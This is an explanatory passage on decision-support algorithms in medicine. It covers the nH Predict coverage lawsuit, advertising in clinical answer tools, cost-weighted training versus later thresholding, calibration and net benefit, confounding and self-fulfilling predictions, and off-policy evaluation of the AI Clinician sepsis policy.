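Insurers, unlike drug makers, usually save money when patients receive less care. nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. It estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others, according to the insurance-industry critic Wendell Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Former patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to end coverage for people in private plans under Medicare, the government-funded insurance mainly for older Americans.

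The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. His insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that the company's Optum division described the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need, and said coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, UnitedHealth Group denied nearly all the allegations.

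Much of the public discussion concerns a supposed error rate of 90%, which Potter traces to the complaint. According to the complaint, about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, then out of every 100,000 patients denied care, 200 appealed and 180 won. We can infer little about the other 99,800 denials from those 200 appeals. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the true error rate lower than 90%. But many patients with equally strong cases may have been too ill to appeal. A reversal also shows that the insurer's decision was wrong, but not necessarily that the software caused the error.

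Even an accurate forecast of a patient's stay is a poor basis for deciding when to end it. If similar patients stay for an average of 20 days, many of them will need longer. Past stays also reflect what insurers were willing to pay for, not only what patients needed. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the news outlet STAT that, according to internal documents, managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. If managers applied that goal to each patient, someone with a 20-day forecast would have less than five hours' leeway. The tool would then determine the length of stay in practice, regardless of how the company described it.

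A judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the remaining question is whether it kept that promise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, required the company to hand over documents on the tool's development goals, its expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, and to disclose any savings it projected on this kind of care. The judge expressly left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

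UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it. The plaintiffs can learn a good deal about what the company wanted from the tool, but they cannot compare its rules with guidelines line by line. They could still learn from its forecasts by having clinicians who had not seen them review a sample of records and judge when each patient was ready to leave. If coverage usually ended on the forecast date even when the clinicians chose a different one, this would be strong evidence that the tool was driving decisions.

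The March order also cites an investigation by US Senate staff, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The court did not make this finding itself. Like the shift in opioid prescribing after the pain alert's launch, the increase may have other causes, such as changes to other company policies at the same time.

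As of early September 2026, the court had not certified the case as a class action. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had given the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request certification and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. These dates may have moved, since the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) from September 1 gave the plaintiffs more time for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. Another insurer, Humana, is contesting a similar lawsuit over the same tool, as its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) shows.

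### Advertising in clinical answer tools

In April 2014 a Practice Fusion employee warned a colleague by email that saying a sponsor's money had influenced clinical decisions "has legal implications." The employee contrasted this with a marketing program that influences prescribing by displaying a banner. The issue has come up again with newer tools that answer doctors' questions. OpenEvidence, for example, uses language models to answer them from the medical literature. It is free for verified US health professionals and earns money from advertising.

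When a company shows doctors advertisements beside its software's answers, its income depends on keeping advertisers and on doctors returning often enough to see the advertisements. That could affect which sources the software searches, how it orders the treatments in an answer, or which user behaviour its designers reward in training, even if no advertiser requests a particular answer. But an advertisement beside an answer does not show that the advertiser influenced it. The two can be entirely separate, as they are when a medical journal prints a drug advertisement beside an article.

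A designer can test for such influence by asking the tool the same questions with a drug's advertising campaign switched on and off, keeping everything else the same. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the test needs many answers. Suppose the tool lists the advertised drug first in 40% of answers without the campaign and 46% with it. This difference could easily be due to chance with 100 answers in each condition, but almost certainly not with 2,000.

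This test would miss an influence that is always present, such as a search index that favours sponsors' publications whether or not a campaign is running. Comparing the answers with independently chosen guidelines could detect that. Neither test would show whether the advertisement itself changes what doctors prescribe when the answer is sound. To find out, the company would have to show the advertisement to a random half of doctors and compare the two groups' later prescriptions.

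### Disclosure rules

Patients and doctors would find these influences easier to judge if they knew who had paid for the advice. US law requires drug companies to report many of their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals in Open Payments, a public federal database, but the database does not cover payments to software vendors.

The 2014 edition of the federal certification standards for medical-records software, under which Practice Fusion certified its software, required that users be able to look up who had developed an evidence-based alert and who had funded its development. From January 2025, a later Department of Health and Human Services rule, HTI-1, required vendors of certified software to make 31 pieces of information available about each predictive model they supplied, including its funding, its intended use, the data behind it and its performance. In December 2025 the department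 proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation, so they may have changed since.

These standards cover certified medical-records software and the tools its developers supply with it. A doctor who opens a separate answer tool on a phone may not get this information. The FDA's condition that health professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation helps them check its medical reasoning, but not who paid for it.

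If a funding disclosure rule had been followed in full, doctors might have learned that an opioid maker had paid for the pain alert, but not that marketing staff had requested one of the treatment options or that the companies measured success by prescriptions. A more useful disclosure would state who could change the recommendations and what the sponsor expected in return for its money. Some researchers have gone further and proposed labels that describe the values built into a model.

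Disclosure also leaves a busy doctor to work out how far to discount the advice. The Practice Fusion settlement put that burden on the vendor instead. An independent organisation had to review and approve every sponsored alert before the company could use it, and the company had to publish documents about its conduct on a website. A reviewer who compared the pain alert's rules with the CDC guideline could have found most of the departures from it before any doctor saw the menu.

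## Weighing missed cases against false alarms

Even with no sponsor to please and a good label to train on, a designer has to account for how bad each kind of error is. If missing a case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the designer can build that ratio into training, so that the model learns above all to avoid missed cases. Alternatively, the designer can train the model to estimate probabilities as accurately as possible and use the ratio only afterwards, to set the threshold for recommending treatment.

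Many designers build the relative weights of missed cases and false alarms into training. Autor and colleagues argue that it is often better to apply the weights after training, even if the designer cares only about the weighted errors.

### Weighting the loss function

A loss function measures a model's errors during training, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the total. The standard loss function for classification is cross-entropy. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of p, the loss is −log p for a patient who has it and −log(1 − p) for a patient who doesn't. For a patient who has pneumonia, the loss is 4.6 if the model gives a probability of 1% and 0.7 if it gives 50%. The model's average loss is lowest when it outputs the true probabilities.

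To build in the costs of error, the designer multiplies the loss for every pneumonia case by a weight, w:

patient has pneumonia: −w × log p

patient does not: −log(1 − p)

Copying the rare cases in the training data, or discarding some of the common ones, has a similar effect. The weights can be large. *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) reports that CheXNeXt, an influential system for reading chest X-rays, penalised missed pneumonia about 100 times as heavily as false alarms. Outside medicine, *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) gives each collision about 50 times the weight of a normal event.

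Designers use weights either because some errors are worse than others or because some diseases are rare, and the two reasons are easy to confuse. If 1% of X-rays show pneumonia, a model can be 99% accurate by never reporting it, so designers often raise the weight on pneumonia cases until X-rays with and without the disease count equally overall. This also sets a threshold for treatment, perhaps without the designer noticing. If a balanced model recommends treatment whenever its output is above 50%, it in effect recommends treatment for everyone whose risk is above the average in the training data. That threshold depends on how common the disease was in the data, not on anyone's preferences.

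Cost weighting rests on the idea that training a model on the human's own objective makes it perform better on that objective. Autor and colleagues call this seemingly obvious idea the "aligned learning premise," and they found it false in both applications they tried.

### Choosing and learning

In their explanation, a classifier learns to tell patients apart and selects an output based on what it has learned. Researchers can analyse a neural network's outputs as if it worked in these two steps, although it doesn't literally do so.

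Weighting gets the choosing right. Suppose the model has learned that the true probability of pneumonia for some X-ray is q. With two classes, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With a weight of 99, this gives:

| True probability | Calculation | Weighted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.99) | 50% |
| 10% | 9.9 / (9.9 + 0.9) | 92% |
| 50% | 49.5 / (49.5 + 0.5) | 99% |

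A true probability of 1% becomes an output of 50%, so software that flags every output above 50% flags exactly the patients whose risk is above 1%. That is the right threshold when a missed case counts 99 times as much as a false alarm.

Weighting the loss makes some differences in risk harder for a network to learn. A patient with a 50% risk is five times as likely to have pneumonia as one with a 10% risk, but their weighted predictions are 99% and 92%, so telling them apart does little to reduce the weighted loss. Training makes many small adjustments to the network, each in the direction that reduces the loss, so a distinction that hardly affects the loss has little influence on what the network learns.

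As a rough illustration, suppose 1% of all patients have pneumonia, and the designer scales the weighted and unweighted loss functions so that a model that predicts a 1% risk for everyone has the same loss under both. In a group with an average risk of 30%, half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk. Learning to separate the two halves reduces the group's average loss by 0.102 without weights, but by only 0.005 with them. Multiplying all the weights by a constant would not help, because the designer would have to make each training adjustment correspondingly smaller to keep training stable.

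This argument has a gap. Someone with a 1% threshold should be treated whether their risk is 10% or 50%, so failing to separate those patients does not change the advice. Weighting harms the decision only if the learning it prevents would also have helped near the threshold. This is plausible for X-rays, since the visual features that separate a 10% risk from a 50% risk may also separate 0.5% from 2%, but it does not follow from the formula. Autor and colleagues also note that weighting increases the reward for learning at extreme probabilities, so it could conceivably help where the early learning is very easy. Experiments are needed to determine whether weighting helps or harms.

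### The X-ray and image experiments

Autor and colleagues used a public collection of chest X-rays with computer-generated disease labels. They kept the 91,324 images with a single label, including "no finding", and trained a 121-layer neural network to choose among all the labels. In each of four conditions, they gave one disease 99 times the weight of every other label. They then trained the same network without weights and converted its predictions afterwards with the multi-class version of the formula. They ran each method five times and evaluated both on images held out of training.

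They compared the methods with two tests. The test of internal alignment is whether the weighted model does best on its own weighted loss. Weighting fails this test if

average weighted loss of the converted predictions < average weighted loss of the weighted model's predictions

The researchers tested external alignment by checking whether the weighted model leads to better decisions. They turned the weighted and unweighted models' predictions into classifications and added up the human's utility, which here counts each correct classification by its weight. Weighting fails this test if the unweighted model's classifications have the higher utility.

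They also tried weighting every label by its rarity. In a second set of experiments, they used everyday photographs and a different kind of network, and put extra weight on cats or maple trees. The table gives the averages over five runs.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted in training | Loss, converted afterwards | Utility, weighted in training | Utility, converted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
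| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (abnormal patches in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| All X-ray labels, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

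Weighted training had a higher loss than converting afterwards for all seven conditions, so it failed the internal test every time. For pneumonia, converting afterwards reduced the loss by 7%, and the worst of its five runs (0.755) had a lower loss than the best run with weighted training (0.796). The two methods' ranges of loss overlapped only for infiltration.

The external results are weaker. Utility rose by 6% for pneumonia but hardly changed for cardiomegaly, infiltration or cats. Most improvements in a probability don't change the decision. Only about 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, so if the test set was similar, the pneumonia result depends on roughly 55 cases among 18,000 images, and a handful of them could shift the average. These experiments are therefore strong evidence that weighting made the probabilities worse, but weaker evidence that it made the advice worse.

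Without the conversion step, the unweighted model's predictions in the pneumonia condition did worse on the weighted measures than those of the model trained with weights. A designer who drops the weights but keeps a 50% cut-off ignores the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms.

### When weighting might help

Most treatment advice involves a yes-or-no prediction, and weighting seems to do little harm in such cases. Caplin and colleagues had earlier trained a model to predict only whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, and found that very heavy weights made its predictions less informative. Autor and colleagues describe this two-class effect as statistically significant but economically small, and suspect that the problem grows with the number of classes.

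A larger clinical comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, after balancing the training data in three ways. They measured how often each model ranked a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The conversion formula changes the probabilities but not their order, so this is a good test of learning. Balancing typically lowered the score by 0.002 to 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one task, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, discarding common cases raised the score from 0.88 to 0.91. The researchers tried only full balancing, so milder weights might behave differently.

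If weighting does so little for learning, the threshold deserves more of the designer's attention than the loss function. In *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) found across nine datasets that the decision rule generally affected costs more than the training objective did.

Weighting may still be useful if training has to stop early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Ordinary training separated the common digits by step 40 but did not begin to separate the rare ones from each other until step 183. With weights, the network made balanced progress on all four by step 70. Their analysis implies that a large enough network eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights. But the X-ray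 experiments showed no such early advantage. For pneumonia, the unweighted model with conversion was ahead after every pass through the data.

The cost of an error can also differ from case to case. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) gave clear-cut cases more weight than borderline ones. This reduced the cost of errors by 14.5% on photographs of injured turkeys and by 20% on artificial data in which the inputs almost fully determined the cost of each error. It increased the cost by 6.6% on photographs of plants and made little difference on online comments or blood-pressure data. Kang and Mussmann suggest that weighting helps when a model can predict the costs from its inputs, but five datasets are too few to establish this.

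The best theoretical argument for training on the decision maker's objective applies to models that are too simple. Suppose the risk of a disease rises steeply until age 60 and then levels off, but the model can fit only a straight line. The line can't be right at every age, so it may be worth accepting larger errors elsewhere to make it accurate near the threshold. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, proved a general version of this for decisions such as how much stock to order. Training on the final objective does better when the model is badly wrong, while estimating first can do better when the model is nearly right. Between these extremes, neither approach is always better, according to Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*.

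In decision support, it is also more practical to weight the two kinds of error after training, because a model trained at 99 to 1 has one person's ratio built into it. A single model that gives accurate probabilities can serve both Anna, whose threshold is 10%, and Ben, whose threshold is 50%.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual rates, so that about 10% of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk have the condition. A weighted model is miscalibrated by design. A doctor who sees "92%" for a patient whose actual risk is 10% may order treatment the patient would not have wanted. A designer can make a similar mistake by applying a 1% threshold to a model already weighted at 99 to 1. This applies the 99-to-1 weighting twice, so the software recommends treatment for anyone with a risk above about 0.01%.

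If the designer knows the weight, the formula also works in reverse:

q = (p/w) / (p/w + 1 − p)

With a weight of 99, a prediction of 92% converts back to about 10%. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) found that the distortion in a pneumonia model's scores was very close to what would be expected from the weights, so the correction should work well for such a model, although it cannot recover distinctions that the model never learned.

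To check calibration, a designer can sort patients into ten groups by predicted risk and compare the average prediction in each group with the share who had the condition. Three numbers summarise the result. The calibration intercept should be 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk. The slope should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the patient had the condition, 0 if not), so lower is better.

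Andersen and colleagues trained a model to find undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of the people in the data had. When the diabetes cases were duplicated, the Brier score rose from 0.027 to 0.162 and the intercept fell from −0.20 to −3.27, but the ranking score stayed at 0.83 and so did not reveal the miscalibration. Checking only the patients who have the disease is also misleading. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition* (2026), weighting improved the Brier score for patients with a condition but worsened it for patients without the condition and for all patients combined.

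The same kind of check can reveal the threshold of software whose weights are secret. The designer looks at the records of patients who scored just above or below the cut-off and calculates what share had the condition. If 25% did, the software in effect has a 25% threshold, whatever number it displays. If users weigh missed cases against false alarms in a way that implies a 10% threshold, the software's advice diverges from their objectives for every patient whose risk is between 10% and 25%. The check requires outcomes for patients on both sides of the cut-off, which a hospital won't have if it tests only the patients the software flags.

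### Net benefit

Calibration does not show how much a wrong threshold matters. Net benefit does, by putting both kinds of error on one scale. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes it as the gain from correct positive predictions minus the loss from false alarms. If t is the decision maker's threshold and n is the number of patients,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

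The last factor is the exchange rate between the two, which is 1/9 at a threshold of 10%.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with sore throats, 300 have a streptococcal infection. The clinic's software recommends antibiotics when the risk of infection is above 50%. The table compares this rule with three alternatives by net benefit per 1,000 patients.

| Who gets antibiotics | Infected patients treated | Uninfected patients treated | Net benefit at Anna's threshold (10%) | Net benefit at Ben's threshold (50%) |
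|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 | 700 | 222 | −400 |
| Risk above 10% | 285 | 315 | 250 | −30 |
| Risk above 50% | 150 | 50 | 144 | 100 |
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For patients like Anna, following the software's recommendations is worse than giving everyone antibiotics, even though its probabilities are accurate. Lowering the cut-off to 10% would raise these patients' net benefit from 144 to 250.

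Decision curve analysis repeats this calculation over a range of thresholds and plots the results alongside lines for treating everyone and treating no one. In the usual curve, the software's cut-off changes with the decision maker's threshold, so the curve shows how useful the model would be if each decision maker could set their own cut-off. To check a system already in use, the designer should also draw a second curve with the cut-off fixed. A large gap between the two curves means the cut-off is the problem and retraining the model is unnecessary.

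A quick version of the check compares two infection rates with the user's threshold. Following the software is better than treating no one if the share of flagged patients who are infected is above the threshold. It is better than treating everyone if the share of unflagged patients who are infected is below the threshold. In the example, 150 of the 800 unflagged patients are infected, or 19%, which is well above Anna's 10%, so the software leaves too many people like her untreated.

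The designer needs a plausible range of thresholds from the people who will use the system, since one average figure would hide the difference between Anna and Ben. Net benefit also assigns the same gain to every infected patient who gets antibiotics. If the drug helps some of them much more than others, an accurate probability of infection is not enough to decide who should take it.

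## Predicting what would happen under each treatment

A patient's risk is the probability of a bad result, and the treatment effect is how much a treatment would change that probability. The patient at highest risk may not be the one the treatment would help most. Elena has a 40% risk of a heart attack, which a preventive drug would lower to 38%. Farid has a 15% risk, which the same drug would lower to 5%. If a clinic has one course of the drug and its software picks the patient at higher risk, Elena gets it, although the drug would reduce Farid's risk by five times as much.

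Treating by risk can go wrong even when there is enough of the drug for everyone. Suppose the drug causes a stroke in 5% of the people who take it, and both patients consider a stroke as bad as a heart attack. Then Elena is better off without the drug, and Farid is better off with it. Software that recommends the drug to everyone whose risk is above 20%, and to no one else, gives both of them the wrong advice, even if its risk estimates are perfect.

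Ranking by risk works if the drug prevents the same proportion of heart attacks in everyone. If that proportion were a fifth, Elena's risk would fall by 8 percentage points and Farid's by 3. A designer who ranks patients this way needs evidence that the proportion is similar across patients.

In the notation of potential outcomes, with Y = 1 for a heart attack and x for what is known about the patient,

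risk without treatment = P(Y⁰ = 1 | x)

treatment effect = P(Y¹ = 1 | x) − P(Y⁰ = 1 | x)

The predicted outcome under each treatment is an average over similar patients. A decision maker needs only this average unless the objective compares a patient's result with what would have happened under a different treatment. A model trained on ordinary medical records estimates neither the average nor that comparison. It predicts what happened to similar patients under the mix of treatments their doctors gave them.

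### Confounding by past treatment

In the mid-1990s a research project trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Software that recommended outpatient treatment for them because of their low predicted risk would have deprived them of the care that lowered their risk.

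Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die without intensive care and 5% would die with it, and that 95% of them receive it. Their recorded death rate is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20%, or 5.75%. If 11% of other patients die, a model that ranks asthmatic patients as low-risk is correctly predicting deaths under current care, but the hospital needs to know what would happen if it did not admit them.

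The project's most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset it scored 0.86 for ranking patients by risk, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each characteristic a weight. The team still judged the network too risky to try on patients. It had presumably learned the asthma pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, the network might have learned to rate them as low risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had the same fault, because they could fix it by changing one weight.

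Caruana and his co-authors later applied a newer kind of model to 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model, which represents each characteristic's effect on risk as a separate graph, was slightly more accurate than logistic regression. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. An expert can edit this kind of model by deleting or redrawing a suspicious graph.

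Redrawing the graph requires knowledge that the data may not contain. If almost every asthmatic patient went to intensive care, the records contain little information about how such patients fare without it, so the expert has to estimate the effect from other evidence. The uncorrected model would also tend to score better in a test on past patients, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had received intensive care too. And an expert will notice only the patterns that look odd, although a plausible-looking graph can be just as misleading.

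Including each patient's treatment as a model input does not necessarily solve the problem, because doctors choose treatments based on factors that also affect the outcome (confounding). The table shows a hypothetical hospital that sends most of its severe cases to intensive care.

| | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths on an ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pneumonia | 24 of 80 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
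| Mild pneumonia | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 25 of 100 (25%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Intensive care lowers the death rate for both severe and mild cases, yet patients in intensive care die more often overall. An analyst who doesn't know how severe each case was sees only the bottom row and concludes that intensive care is dangerous. Knowing the severity of each case makes it possible to calculate that 17.5% of the 200 patients would have died if all had gone to intensive care, compared with 30% if all had stayed on the ward.

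The correction can fail if doctors chose treatments based on something missing from the records, which is a risk in any analysis of ordinary care. It also requires that some patients of each kind received each treatment, which analysts can check by counting.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

Once a hospital uses a model to choose treatments, the model changes the outcomes it is supposed to predict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the best chance of surviving. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But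 fast-growing tumours also respond better to it, so the hospital now treats only the patients who don't benefit.

The researchers give no survival figures for this example, but the following would fit it. Each group has 100 patients, and radiotherapy has no effect on slow-growing tumours.

| | Six-month survival before the model | Six-month survival after |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60%, with radiotherapy | 60%, with radiotherapy |
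| Fast-growing tumour | 40%, with radiotherapy | 20%, without radiotherapy |

Twenty more people now die within six months, but the model's ranking score rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the harm fell on the patients it had already predicted would do badly.

Conversely, a good model can appear inaccurate. If doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, those patients have fewer heart attacks than predicted, and the model appears to have overestimated their risk. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw software that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

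Calibration is more informative here than ranking. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and his co-authors prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has made no useful difference, because doctors either treat everyone as they did before or have changed treatment only for patients on whom it has no effect. A loss of calibration is so a reason to find out what changed and for whom. In the radiotherapy example, just retraining the model on the new records would be a mistake, because the new model would correctly predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and they would still go untreated.

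The proof covers a deliberately simple case, with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. But in simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the ranking scores of harmful models often held steady or rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. The example also reflects real practice, since doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Whether this harms those patients depends on how much they would have gained from treatment, which a prognostic score does not estimate.

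### The AI Clinician

Some systems try to learn the effects of treatment directly. The best-known is the AI Clinician, which researchers led from Imperial College London published in 2018. It was designed to choose treatment for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) describes how doctors usually give intravenous fluids to raise blood pressure, then add vasopressors, which tighten the blood vessels, if the fluids are not enough. Doctors disagree about the right balance between the two, and they have to reconsider it as the patient's condition changes.

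The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning to find a policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to every condition a patient might be in. It learned only from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one teaching hospital in Boston. The researchers reserved 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive care units for the final test.

They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis. At each step they recorded 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and other illnesses. A clustering program then grouped similar steps into 750 "states". Two further states, death and discharge, marked the end of a patient's course.

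At each step the program could choose one of five levels of each treatment, or 25 combinations in all.

| Level | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | Fluid (mL per four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 50 |
| 3 | 0.08 to 0.22 | 50 to 180 |
| 4 | 0.22 to 0.45 | 180 to 530 |
| 5 | Above 0.45 | Above 530 |

The researchers counted how often each combination, given in each state, led to each possible next state. For safety, they left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. A patient who was alive after 90 days earned a reward of +100, and one who died earned −100. The program could then calculate the value of giving combination a in state s:

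Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

Here s′ stands for each possible next state, T is the probability of moving to it, R is any reward received there, and V is the value of continuing with the best available treatment from then on. The factor 0.99 makes later results count slightly less. In each state, the policy chooses the combination with the highest Q. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In the test data, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%.

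Survival was the only objective, so a patient who survived with a lasting disability counted as much as one who recovered completely. The method also treated all patients in the same state as interchangeable. Suppose two patients have similar readings, but a doctor can see that one is deteriorating and gives that patient a higher dose. If that patient dies, the program treats the death as evidence against the higher dose.

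In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues responded to some of their critics. To check their model of how patients move between states, they simulated 2.5 million courses of treatment under the doctors' own policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, almost exactly the real figure of 22.5%. This confirms that the model could reproduce the results of the care doctors had given, but it could still be wrong about care they had not given. Similarly, the pneumonia model's predictions for asthmatic patients were right for the care those patients had received, but would have been wrong if they had been sent home.

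### Reweighting past cases

The researchers estimated how well the policy would work without trying it on patients. They used off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results of one policy from the records of patients treated under another. Their method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched what the new policy recommends. Suppose 100 patients are in the same state and doctors gave 20 of them the recommended dose. Each of the 20 counts as five patients, so if 15 of them survived, the estimated survival rate under the policy is 75%.

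When treatment involves many decisions, the weights multiply:

weight = product over all steps of (policy's probability of the dose given ÷ doctors' probability of the dose given)

A policy that always gives one dose has a probability of zero for every other dose, so a single mismatch with the doctors' choice would remove the patient from the calculation. The researchers therefore assumed that the policy would give its preferred combination 99% of the time, with the remaining 1% split evenly among the other 24. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but one mismatch still makes a patient count about 2,400 times less than a match would, if the doctors' probabilities are the same in both cases.

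Few patients receive the recommended treatment at every step. The average stay in the training data lasted about 14 steps. If doctors had an even chance of choosing the recommended combination at each step, about one patient in 16,000 would match throughout, or roughly five of the 79,073 in the test data. The result would depend largely on whether those five survived. In practice, a match at one step makes a match at the next more likely, because a patient who needs no drugs for one four-hour period often needs none for the next. This increases the number of complete matches, but the matching patients may be unusually healthy.

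A designer can measure the problem with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 10 patients out of 1,000 each have a weight of 100 and the rest each have 0.01, the effective sample size is about 10.

On the scale from −100 to +100, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5 in the test data, and the doctors' policy had 56.9. Ignoring the 0.99 discount, a value of 84.5 implies that about 8% of patients die. With the discount, the implied death rate is even lower. In the test data, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. For this estimate to be right, the policy would have had to halve mortality by adjusting two existing treatments, after more than a decade in which every new treatment for sepsis had failed to reduce it.

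Jeter and colleagues cast doubt on the method in 2019 by pointing out that a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored better than the doctors did. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this comparison was unfair. Reweighting discards patients who received any drug when it evaluates a no-drug policy, which leaves only the healthiest. They argued that their own policy could not have gained much from the same bias because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

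The reply is right about the no-drug policy, but by its own account, this kind of evaluation can give a high score to a policy that would kill people. The reply also doesn't show that the AI Clinician avoids this problem. The AI Clinician recommended no vasopressor about 70% of the time, so the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations throughout could still have been mostly those who never needed one.

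The researchers also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the gap widened. Confounding could also produce this pattern. Doctors keep raising the dose when a patient fails to respond, so the patients whose doses most exceed a moderate recommendation will often be those who were already dying.

Some of the researchers' other checks were more reassuring. They delayed the slower laboratory results by four hours, in case the program had used results that doctors did not yet have, and the policy's estimated value hardly changed. Doctors had also chosen the recommended combination more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. The researchers offered this as evidence of safety, but it also means that the other 237 states had very few cases from which to judge the advice. The researchers described the system as "nowhere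 near ready as a medical device" and called for prospective trials.

Off-policy evaluation is reliable only if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes. Doctors must also have chosen the recommended treatment often enough in every state that matters, and the analyst must accurately estimate how often they chose it. The effective sample size can reveal that doctors chose the recommended treatment too rarely, but not that the recorded state is incomplete.

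### Learned treatment policies since 2018

Researchers have continued to develop policies of this kind, but Yu and Huang (2023) wrote in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* that the field still faced "a severe evaluation challenge". Another concern is the four-hour step, which Komorowski's team acknowledged was coarse. If a program averages a patient's blood pressure over the same four hours in which a doctor changes the dose, some of the readings come after the change, and the program can count an effect of the treatment as a reason for giving it. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) and *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) investigate the choice of step length.

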